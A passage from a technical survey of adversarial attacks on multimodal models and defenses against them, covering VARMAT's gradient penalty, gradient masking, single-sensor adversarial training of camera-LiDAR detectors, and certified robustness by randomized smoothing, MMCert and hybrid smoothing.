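|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Softmax, $T = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Softmax, $T = 0.5$ | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| All on video | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |

On CMU-MOSEI, reallocating the budget of a ten-step PGD attack made little difference to an undefended model. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the model's robust accuracy was 22.87% under the ordinary attack and 21.69% under the reallocated one. Reallocation had a larger effect on some adversarially trained models. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it lowered the robust accuracy of a model trained with the fast method FGSM-PCO from 61.73% to 53.63%. For the other three fast methods, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 5.1 points.

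The reallocated attack may change one modality by more than the ordinary attack's limit, which an attacker with a separate limit for each modality couldn't do. These figures therefore don't show that the ordinary attack was badly optimized.

### Penalizing the gradients

During training, VARMAT adds the following term to the loss:

$$\beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|_F$$

All modalities have the same coefficient $\beta$, but a given percentage cut in gradient norm lowers the penalty most for the most sensitive modality. If the gradient norms are 3 for video and 1 for audio, a 10% cut lowers the video norm by 0.3 and the audio norm by only 0.1. Zhang and colleagues chose $\beta$ based on the size of an undefended model's gradients, using 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI and 50 for their other two datasets. They found that the penalty added little training time.

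The product penalty, which penalizes the score $s_m$ itself, did worse than the gradient penalty once the attacks were on inputs, even though $s_m$ predicts the damage directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature size may correlate with vulnerability in a trained model but isn't safe to train against, partly because the features may lose useful information.

Simple rescaling can't explain the failure, because it leaves the product $s_m$ unchanged. Suppose a model multiplies one modality's features by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10. Its predictions stay the same. The gradient norm falls to a tenth, but the attacker may now make perturbations ten times as large, so the model is as easy to fool as before. Rescaling can therefore lower the gradient penalty without making the model more robust.

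A steep encoder is a more likely cause. If an encoder maps every clip close to one of two opposite points, perturbing the features by half their size isn't enough to cross the midpoint, but a tiny change to a clip near the encoder's threshold can move its features from one point to the other. Neither penalty acts on the encoder's response to its input. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report input attacks on models trained without a penalty, so their results don't show whether the gradient penalty makes a model more or less robust to those attacks.

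### Results on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to four fast adversarial training methods. FGSM-RS starts each attack from a random point, and the other three reuse information from earlier passes through the data. The model was HighMMT, a transformer that *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer* (2022) introduced to handle many kinds of input. Besides CMU-MOSEI, they used UR-FUNNY, where the task is to predict whether a segment of a TED talk is humorous, and AVMNIST, where the task is to identify a digit from an image and a sound recording. The table shows robust accuracy in percent under the reallocated PGD attack with $\lambda = 0.5$, before and after adding the penalty.

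| Fast method | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.1 → 64.9 | 38.2 → 54.0 | 0.3 → 0.8 |
| FGSM-EP | 58.9 → 65.0 | 47.7 → 54.5 | 0.1 → 8.5 |
| FGSM-MEP | 58.7 → 64.2 | 44.5 → 52.4 | 0.2 → 2.6 |
| FGSM-PCO | 53.6 → 58.2 | 35.8 → 58.0 | 0.4 → 0.8 |

The penalty helps in all twelve cases. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 points for the three datasets in their abstract, but these are the largest gains for each dataset across all the combinations of training method and attack they tried. The average gains in the table are 6.5, 13.2 and 3.0 points. On CMU-MOSEI with the smaller budget of 0.2, the gains under ordinary PGD were between 1.1 and 3.6 points.

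A model that always gives the same answer is immune to attack, and it scores 50% on a two-way task with equally common answers. The UR-FUNNY models went from below that score to between 2 and 8 points above it. CMU-MOSEI is also usually a two-way task, according to *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026). On AVMNIST, which has ten digits, a constant answer would score about 10%, and no model in the table reaches that.

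The best AVMNIST result also came with the largest drop in clean accuracy. Adding the penalty to FGSM-EP lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 67.72% to 62.16%, and adding it to FGSM-PCO lowered it from 68.10% to 66.76%. On the other two datasets, clean accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, always by less than 2 points.

The adversarial training in these comparisons may have been weak. All the models were trained against perturbations with $\lambda = 0.01$, but the tests used perturbations 20 and 50 times as large. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from compensating for that mismatch, and a baseline trained against larger perturbations would show how much.

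#### What happens when training concentrates on one modality

Zhang and colleagues also tried other ways of using the vulnerability scores on CMU-MOSEI. This table gives accuracy in percent under ordinary PGD with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on every modality | 55.8 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| The same, with the penalty on every modality | 68.5 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 65.6 |
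| The same, with the penalty only on the most vulnerable | 62.6 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| Attacks on video only | 51.9 | 60.0 | 62.8 | 65.0 |
| Reallocated attacks | 35.5 | 17.5 | 52.1 | 26.6 |

Penalizing only the most vulnerable modality in each epoch gives 37% to 63% of the full gain. Training on the reallocated attack works much worse than ordinary adversarial training, even though that attack is stronger at test time. One likely reason is that the limits change from epoch to epoch, so the model trains heavily on one modality and very little on the others.

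VARMAT also aims to make the modalities more equally vulnerable, but the evidence that it does so is mixed. In tests that attacked one modality at a time, it improved robustness for the most vulnerable modalities and preserved it for the rest. If the vulnerability scores had become equal, reallocating the budget would no longer help the attacker. But on CMU-MOSEI with $\lambda = 0.5$, reallocation still lowered accuracy by an average of 4.5 points with the penalty, compared with 4.7 points without it. The penalty seems to have made the models more robust overall without making their vulnerabilities much more equal.

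### Could the gradients be hiding the weakness?

A model trained to have small gradients may withstand gradient attacks without becoming robust. In this problem, called gradient masking, perturbations that would fool the model still exist, but the gradient no longer points toward them.

Large logits can make gradients small. The factor $1/(1+e^{G})$ that slowed the weaker encoder's training also shrinks the attacker's gradient as the lead $G$ grows. Multiplying all the logits by 2.5 changes no prediction, on clean or attacked inputs, but for an example with a lead of 4 it makes the gradient about 160 times smaller. PGD can still work with a small gradient because it rescales each step or uses only the signs. It fails if the gradient rounds to zero or leads to a local maximum of the loss where the prediction is still correct.

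The problem was common in older image defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six completely and one partially, running their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps. They also list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
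- Attacks without access to the model do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random search finds successful perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

VARMAT's results show neither the first nor the last of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. Ten-step attacks did more damage than one-step attacks in every comparison, and on CMU-MOSEI the larger budget always did more damage than the smaller one. The published tests don't cover the other three signs. Even showing none of the five wouldn't rule out gradient obfuscation, because Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a counterexample that passes the whole checklist.

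Ten steps may be too few for this attack. Each step is a tenth of the limit, so an attack that starts from the clean features reaches the limit only if every step points the same way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that twice as many steps do no further damage, and also trying attacks that don't use gradients. These checks are especially relevant to sound and video, because Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that many-step attacks on audio-visual models didn't always beat one-step attacks and could get stuck as the number of steps grew.

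Fast adversarial training is a known source of masking. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed an image classifier as it collapsed during one-step training. After the collapse, its robust accuracy was 86% under a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack broke it. A ten-step test would catch a failure like this, but not every overestimate of robustness. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retested more than twenty fast training methods on images with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, some of which need no gradients.

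| Image classifier | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PCO, CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 54.2% | 48.5% |
| FGSM-PCO, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.6% | 18.7% | 11.2% |
| SSAT, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 51.5% | 38.3% |
| ZeroGrad, CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 51.1% | 45.9% |

Using five times as many attack steps barely changes these scores, but different attacks lower them a lot. Models trained with many-step attacks also lose about 5 to 7 points, so a drop of that size doesn't prove masking. It is more worrying for VARMAT that PGD can rank two training methods in the wrong order. Of two other fast methods, SSAT scores slightly higher than ZeroGrad under both PGD attacks but 7.6 points lower under AutoAttack.

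Gradient penalties don't have to cause masking. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) tested them on images with gradient-free attacks and found no sign of it. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained an image transformer with such a penalty and no adversarial examples. It kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. The penalty worked well only in networks with smooth activation functions, and a ResNet with ordinary ReLU units couldn't learn under it. Both papers penalized gradients at the input, however, whereas VARMAT penalizes gradients at the features.

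So ten-step PGD on features doesn't rule out masking in VARMAT. Stronger tests are practical, since *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) ran AutoAttack on images, video, audio and point clouds. The input attacks that Zhang and colleagues already ran could also provide a simple check. Their FGSM-RS model with the gradient penalty did far worse under those attacks than under feature attacks with $\lambda = 0.5$. If the input attacks moved each modality's features by less than half the features' size, the feature attack missed perturbations it was allowed to use. If they moved the features further, the weakness is in the encoder.

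### Training a detector on attacks against one sensor

In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when adversarial training covers only one input. They trained their camera-LiDAR detectors on attacks against the image, the LiDAR points, or both at once. The perturbation covered either the whole input or only the boxes around cars. The table gives the early-fusion detector's mean average precision on clean scenes. A dash marks a missing figure.

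| Attacks used in training | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Whole image | 0.200 | 0.411 |
| Image, car boxes only | – | 0.441 |
| All LiDAR points | 0.301 | 0.398 |
| LiDAR, car boxes only | 0.338 | 0.412 |
| Both sensors, whole input | – | 0.424 |
| Both sensors, car boxes only | – | 0.446 |

Training on whole-image attacks reduced the Waymo detector's clean precision by 45%. For example, a late-fusion detector trained this way drew very large boxes that contained the car but no longer showed where it ended. The losses on KITTI were smaller, perhaps because those models started from weights already trained on Waymo.

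Adversarial training often failed even against the attack it used. Early fusion became less robust to image attacks at every budget except very large ones, where all the detectors did badly. Late fusion improved, but only against whole-image attacks. A camera-only detector benefited from the same training at small budgets, so a detector can learn from these image attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks made early fusion clearly more robust to attacks on the full set of points. But when the attack was confined to car boxes, the detector without adversarial training did better than any of the trained ones.

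Robustness to attacks on the other sensor usually fell as well, which Wang and colleagues call a "cross-channel externality". The drop was severe when they trained on whole-image attacks and tested on LiDAR attacks, and milder the other way round. Confining the training attacks to car boxes reduced the drop, and one late-fusion detector trained on LiDAR attacks inside the boxes showed none.

Some of this harm is the loss of clean precision. A detector that starts at 0.200 will score below one that starts at 0.361 under any weak attack, and the LiDAR attacks on these detectors were weak. Showing that the other sensor itself became more vulnerable would require comparing each detector's score under attack with its own clean score.

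#### Why the other sensor can suffer

Kim and Ghosh's linear model shows how a real shift in vulnerability could arise. When the shared information is split evenly, as in the earlier example, an attack on either source can move the output by at most $6\varepsilon$. Training only on attacks against source 1 would favor moving all the shared weight to source 2. An attack on source 1 could then move the output by only $\varepsilon$, but an attack on source 2 could move it by $11\varepsilon$. Clean predictions would stay perfect, so this mechanism can't explain the drop in clean precision.

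The same example suggests a limit to joint training. An attack on both sources at once can move the output by $12\varepsilon$ under any split without negative weights, so training on such attacks does not favor the even split. Training on whichever single-source attack does more damage would favor it, and Kim and Ghosh did this with random noise.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, joint training helped only slightly. Early fusion became somewhat more robust to attacks on the whole image and on all the LiDAR points. Late fusion remained less robust to image attacks than it had been without adversarial training, and every fusion detector did worse against LiDAR attacks inside car boxes. Of the joint methods, training with attacks confined to the boxes nearly always gave the best results, even when the test attacks covered the whole input. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites this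 study for the cross-sensor harm and presents joint training as the remedy, a more optimistic account than the study's own.

The training method may also have hurt the detectors. Wang and colleagues used FGSM-RS, which trains on one-step attacks from random starting points and was among the least stable methods on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark. In AVOD, Wang and colleagues' other detector, training on one sensor made that sensor slightly more robust but still harmed the other, so training doesn't always harm the sensor it is applied to.

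### Adding protection or moving it

VARMAT and the single-sensor experiments both concentrate on one modality, but VARMAT also keeps attacking all the others. The version trained only on video attacks is closer to Wang and colleagues' method. Under a joint attack, it scored at most 4 points below the version trained on attacks on every modality. That loss is much milder than the harm to the detectors, though the joint attack doesn't show what happened to text and audio separately.

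Extra adversarial training on the weak modality therefore seems useful when the other modalities are still trained against attacks, and risky when it replaces their training. Results from other models fit this pattern. In Yang, Wei and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds model, adversarial training on both inputs roughly halved the damage from an attack on the sound without making the frames more vulnerable. In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2026) trained image-text matching models against attacks on both inputs, and did better than earlier defenses that protected only the image.

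The two studies also protect different parts of the model. Wang and colleagues attacked the raw image and the LiDAR points, so their training had to make the whole network robust. VARMAT starts from the features and does not make the encoders more robust, which may be why it loses so little clean accuracy on two of its three datasets.

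## Guarantees with a separate limit for each modality

The accuracy of VARMAT's models under ten-step PGD is only an upper limit on their robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's prediction on an example. Certified accuracy, the share of test examples that are both correctly predicted and certified, therefore gives a lower limit.

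The margin bound could supply such proofs, but it needs sensitivities that are very hard to compute for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by adding noise, which limits the sensitivity regardless of the network's internal structure.

### A radius from a vote

The method makes many copies of an input and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels every copy, and the most common label is the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing the result of this vote. With two classes, the argument runs as follows:

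1. Suppose the base classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies correctly. An attack $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of copies by $\|\delta\|_2$ but doesn't change its shape.
2. Many base classifiers would produce the same share $p$. The one that this attack hurts most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, so the attack pushes copies straight across it.
3. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the share of a bell curve that lies below $u$ standard deviations. For that worst classifier, the correct share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$.
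4. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the certified radius.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64 if the correct label gets 90% of the votes and 1.16 if it gets 99%. The formula remains valid with more than two classes, because a label with more than half of the votes can't lose. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it also covers transformers that mix their modalities early. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the base classifier on its own.

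The certificate uses a lower confidence limit on $p$ because $p$ must be estimated from a finite number of copies. If 100 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.933, which caps the radius at $1.5\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the cap is about $3.2\sigma$.

More noise increases the radius but makes the copies harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' 2019 models reached 67% ordinary accuracy with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$. Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

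### Certified accuracy over two limits

With several inputs, each can have its own noise level. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, did this for detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. Dividing each input by its noise level reduces the problem to the ordinary one. For a classifier with limits $\varepsilon_a$ on the sound and $\varepsilon_v$ on the frame, the guarantee holds if

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_a^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \frac{\varepsilon_v^2}{\sigma_v^2}} < \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

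Each limit keeps its own unit. Choosing the two noise levels still decides how much protection each input gets.

When each of two modalities has its own limit, certified accuracy is a surface instead of a curve. Suppose a model is tested on 100 clips, with $\sigma_a = 0.5$ and $\sigma_v = 1$. It gets 20 clips wrong. The other 80 fall into four groups of 20, with correct shares of 99.9%, 98%, 90% and 75%.

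| Limit on the sound | Frame limit 0 | Frame limit 1 | Frame limit 2 | Frame limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clips with a 90% vote share are proven safe against a change of 0.5 to the sound or a change of 1 to the frame, but the proof doesn't hold if the attacker makes both changes. No tighter formula based on these votes alone could fix this, because Cohen and colleagues showed that beyond the certified radius there is always some base classifier with the same votes that the attack would fool.

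Huang and colleagues' experiments don't explore such a surface. In a driving simulator, their attacker rotates or shifts the car ahead, which changes the camera image and the LiDAR points together. Under rotation, the best fusion model provably detected the car in every case, 25 percentage points more than single-sensor models. This is evidence that fusion can improve certified robustness, but only against an attacker who can't change the two inputs independently.

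### Hiding most of each input

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) limits how many elements (pixels, video frames or sound samples, for example) the attacker may alter in each input, but not how much each one changes. The method hides most of each input instead of adding noise, keeping only $k_1$ randomly chosen elements of the first modality and $k_2$ of the second. The base model labels many such random selections, and the method returns the most common label.

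The basic argument comes from randomized ablation, the method of Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. If the kept elements include none of the altered ones, the base model receives exactly what it would have received without the attack, so that vote can't change. When an attacker alters $r_i$ of the $n_i$ elements in modality $i$, the chance of missing all of them is

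$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

The attack can therefore lower the leading label's share of the votes by at most $1-q$ and raise a rival's share by at most $1-q$. Apart from a tiny rounding term, MMCert's guarantee holds if the leading label is ahead by at least $2(1-q)$.

For single images, Levine and Feizi's certificates on handwritten digits covered 8 altered pixels at the median, while actual attacks needed more than 31. The true median number of pixels an attacker must alter lies somewhere between these figures.

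Wang, Fu and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, in which actors speak with one of seven emotions, and on KITTI Road, where the model marks the drivable road using a color image and a depth image. Their baseline was randomized ablation on a pooled list of elements from both inputs. For RAVDESS, MMCert kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 sound elements. With 8 altered elements in each input, it certified more than 40% of the clips, while the baseline certified none. MMCert also beat the baseline on KITTI Road at every pair of limits they tried.

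The first gap is as large as it is partly because of the number of votes. At these limits, the baseline's proof requires a vote share above 0.96. The experiments used only 100 copies, and even a unanimous vote of 100 proves a share of just 0.93, so the baseline could only score zero. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies would prove 0.99, which would be enough. MMCert requires a lead of 0.78, which 100 copies can establish. MMCert still has a real advantage here because it can keep fewer sound elements without also keeping fewer frames.

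The type of change matters too. The next table assumes ten affected elements in each input. The second column follows from the paper's theorem.

| Attack | Lead needed in the vote | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alter ten elements | 0.93 | 0% |
| Add ten elements | 0.78 | Over 40% |
| Delete ten elements | 0.46 | Over 60% |

Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies can't prove a lead of 0.93, so the zero in the first row doesn't show that the model is fragile. More copies would allow guarantees against only slightly larger attacks. With 12 altered elements in each input, the required lead exceeds 1, which no vote can reach, so a guarantee would require a different choice of $k_1$ and $k_2$.

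Equal limits again allow a much larger share of the video to change than of the audio. Each 3.6-second clip has 79,380 sound elements, or 22,050 per second, so each "audio frame" is a single sample of the waveform. Eight of them last less than half a millisecond, while eight video frames are 7% of the clip. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks such as PGD under an L-infinity limit, which changes nearly every sample slightly.

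On KITTI Road, Wang, Fu and colleagues also varied how they split a total of 10,000 kept pixels between the two modalities. The split made little difference when the attacker could alter the same number of pixels in both. When the attacker could alter more depth pixels, keeping fewer depth pixels worked better. To use this result, a defender has to guess in advance which sensor the attacker can reach more easily.

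### Picture noise and word changes together

Gaussian noise suits pictures but not words, so Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the two differently in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They add Gaussian noise to the picture and, with probability $\beta$, replace each token (a word or part of a word) in the part of the text open to attack with a random one. The attacker may change the picture by up to $\varepsilon$ in the L2 norm and the text by up to $d$ tokens.

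#### The joint worst case

The proof again finds the base classifier that the attack would harm most, among those that would produce the observed votes. For each possible noisy copy, it compares the copy's likelihood before and after the attack. The worst classifier is right on the copies whose likelihood falls by the largest factor and wrong on the others.

With text alone, many copies tie in this ranking, and the proof may have to count part of a tied group. Adding Gaussian noise to the picture breaks the ties, so a single cutoff $t$ describes the worst classifier. Let $P(z)$ and $P'(z)$ be the probabilities of noisy text $z$ before and after the attack, $\gamma(z)$ the ratio $P'(z)/P(z)$, and $r$ the size of the change to the picture. The cutoff solves

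$$\sum_z P(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\right) = p$$

The left side rises steadily with $t$, so a computer can find the cutoff by repeatedly halving an interval. The worst possible vote share after the attack is then

$$V = \sum_z P'(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)} - \frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)$$

A larger change to the image never raises $V$, so it is enough to check the largest permitted change, $r = \varepsilon$. The certificate uses the lowest $V$ over all permitted text changes. With the usual kinds of text noise, $V$ depends only on how many tokens changed, so there is no need to check every wording.

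#### Why two guarantees don't add up to one

Suppose a filter flags 90% of the noisy copies of a harmful meme, and it calls a meme harmful if it flags more than 10% of the copies. For simplicity, the text noise hides each word with probability 0.25 instead of replacing it.

- If the attacker changes only the picture, by a distance $\sigma$, the flagged share can fall to 61%.
- If the attacker changes only one word, 75% of the new copies show a word that the filter never saw in the original copies, so the proof has to assume that it misses all of them. The other 25% of copies hide the word. At least 15 of the original 90 points came from such copies, so 15% remains.
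- If the attacker makes both changes, the picture can also turn most of those 15 points, and only 5.7% remains.

Either change alone leaves the meme above the 10% threshold, but the two together may not, because each guarantee depends on votes that the other attack can take away. Delattre and colleagues note that a picture certificate holds only while the text is fixed, and vice versa.

#### Results on memes

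They tested the method with LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and pictures as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 memes that the model labeled unsafe only when given both the text and the picture, and let the attacker append tokens to the text. The table gives averages over 100 memes for which at least one method could prove a guarantee.

| Noise on | Image radius | Appended tokens |
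|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The 3.76 in the last row is the radius when the attacker may append one token, so the row isn't one joint guarantee. At the largest text limit the method could certify for each meme, the average radius was 3.21. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average text limit fell to 0.33, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. Replacing one word, such as "love" with "hate", can change a meme's meaning.

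With $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy on the joint surface was 38% for an image limit of 0.5 and three appended tokens. With five or more appended tokens, the method could certify almost nothing.

These limits depend on an unusually lenient voting rule. The filter calls a meme unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies get that label. With $\sigma = 1$, a meme flagged in half of its copies gets an image radius of 3.91, whereas a majority rule would give it zero. The rule matters even more for text. With $\beta = 0.25$, all $d$ appended tokens disappear from only $0.25^d$ of the copies, and with a large vocabulary the proof can rely on little beyond those copies. Their share drops below the threshold at eight tokens, which fits the maximum of seven that Delattre and colleagues report. Under a majority rule, the same noise couldn't protect against even one appended token.

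A lenient rule makes sense if missing an unsafe meme is much worse than flagging a harmless one. But the memes in these tests were all unsafe, so the certified accuracies don't measure how many harmless ones the filter would flag. The method is also slow, taking about 500 seconds per meme on a high-end processor to cover the full range of text limits.

Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert's kind of subsampling on about 100 memes, and report that none passed the certification threshold once they hid half or more of each input. This comparison must have used a stricter threshold than the 0.0046% in their own method, because the average flagged share was still 12% with half of each input kept. Their conclusion probably holds anyway, because when half of the tokens are kept, one altered token can affect half of the votes, far more than the 12% available. Hiding parts of the input suits tasks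 where the evidence repeats across many frames or pixels, but these memes often depend on one word and one detail of the picture.

### Smoothing the encoder of a large model

A model that writes free text has no short list of labels to vote on. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the image encoder's features over noisy copies and prove that an attack can't turn the result too far from the clean features. If $S$ is the average of $(1 + \text{cosine similarity})/2$ between the noisy and clean features, the similarity after an attack of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

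$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

With $S = 0.95$ and an attack half as long as $\sigma$, the similarity can't fall below 0.75. Ordinary encoders perform poorly on noisy images, so Xia and colleagues add a small network that removes noise before the image is encoded and another that corrects the features. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the two networks raised CLIP's average certified radius, within which the similarity provably stays above 0.5, from 0.10 to 0.46.

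The upper and lower limits are far apart. The proof covered 37% of the images at a radius of 0.5, while the strongest attack tried didn't bring the upper limit below 0.5 for any image.

This certifies the image encoder, and the guarantee extends to the answer only when a simple rule turns the features into a prediction. On 50 ImageNet classes, a classifier that compares CLIP's features with one prototype per class had 50.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Certified accuracy was much lower for matching photographs to captions, where many candidates are close together.

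For large multimodal models, Xia and colleagues test robustness with attacks instead of proving it. Smoothing raised the captioning accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, from 1% to 63% under one strong attack. That attack could change every pixel by 16/255. On a 224-by-224 picture, this can amount to an L2 length of 24, about 50 times CLIP's average certified radius. Jain and colleagues describe certifying the whole chain, from fusion to the generated text, as an open challenge.

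### What the noise costs a weak modality

When a certificate is based on one vote for all modalities, noise in one modality affects the guarantees for the others. If noise makes the sound useless, the vote share $p$ falls, and the guarantee for the frame shrinks. In an invented example, the frame's noise stays at 1 while the sound's noise doubles from 0.5 to 1, which lowers $p$ from 98% to 90%. The radius against an attack on the sound alone rises from 1.03 to 1.28, but the radius against an attack on the frame alone falls from 2.05 to 1.28.

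If the model ignores a modality, adding noise to it doesn't change the votes, so its certified radius can grow without limit. A large radius may therefore mean only that the model doesn't use that input, the same shortcut that Tian and Xu found in attack scores. Certified results need to be reported with the model's accuracy on each modality alone, measured under the noise that the certificate uses.

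Delattre and colleagues' results show that noise can harm one input much more than another. With a denoiser, accuracy was 89% when Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ was added to the image. Replacing a quarter of the tokens throughout the text reduced accuracy to 32%. Accuracy was 95% when the same replacement rate applied only to the region where an attacker could append tokens, because the original words were left intact.

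Training can reduce the performance lost to noise. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) found that adapting only the text side of a medical model to noisy images worked poorly at high noise levels, and that the image side needed adapting too.

The tests of MMCert and hybrid smoothing don't measure how uneven modality quality affects the guarantee. MMCert keeps only 1.3% of the sound samples, on average 3.6 milliseconds apart, which probably leaves little information about a voice's pitch. Its certified emotion labels may come mostly from the faces, but Wang, Fu and colleagues don't report accuracy from either input alone. They test different values of $k_1$ and $k_2$, which changes how much of each input the model sees and how much the attacker can alter, but not how informative the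 inputs are. For hybrid smoothing, Delattre and colleagues chose memes for which neither part is enough alone, so their test doesn't pair a strong modality with a weak one.
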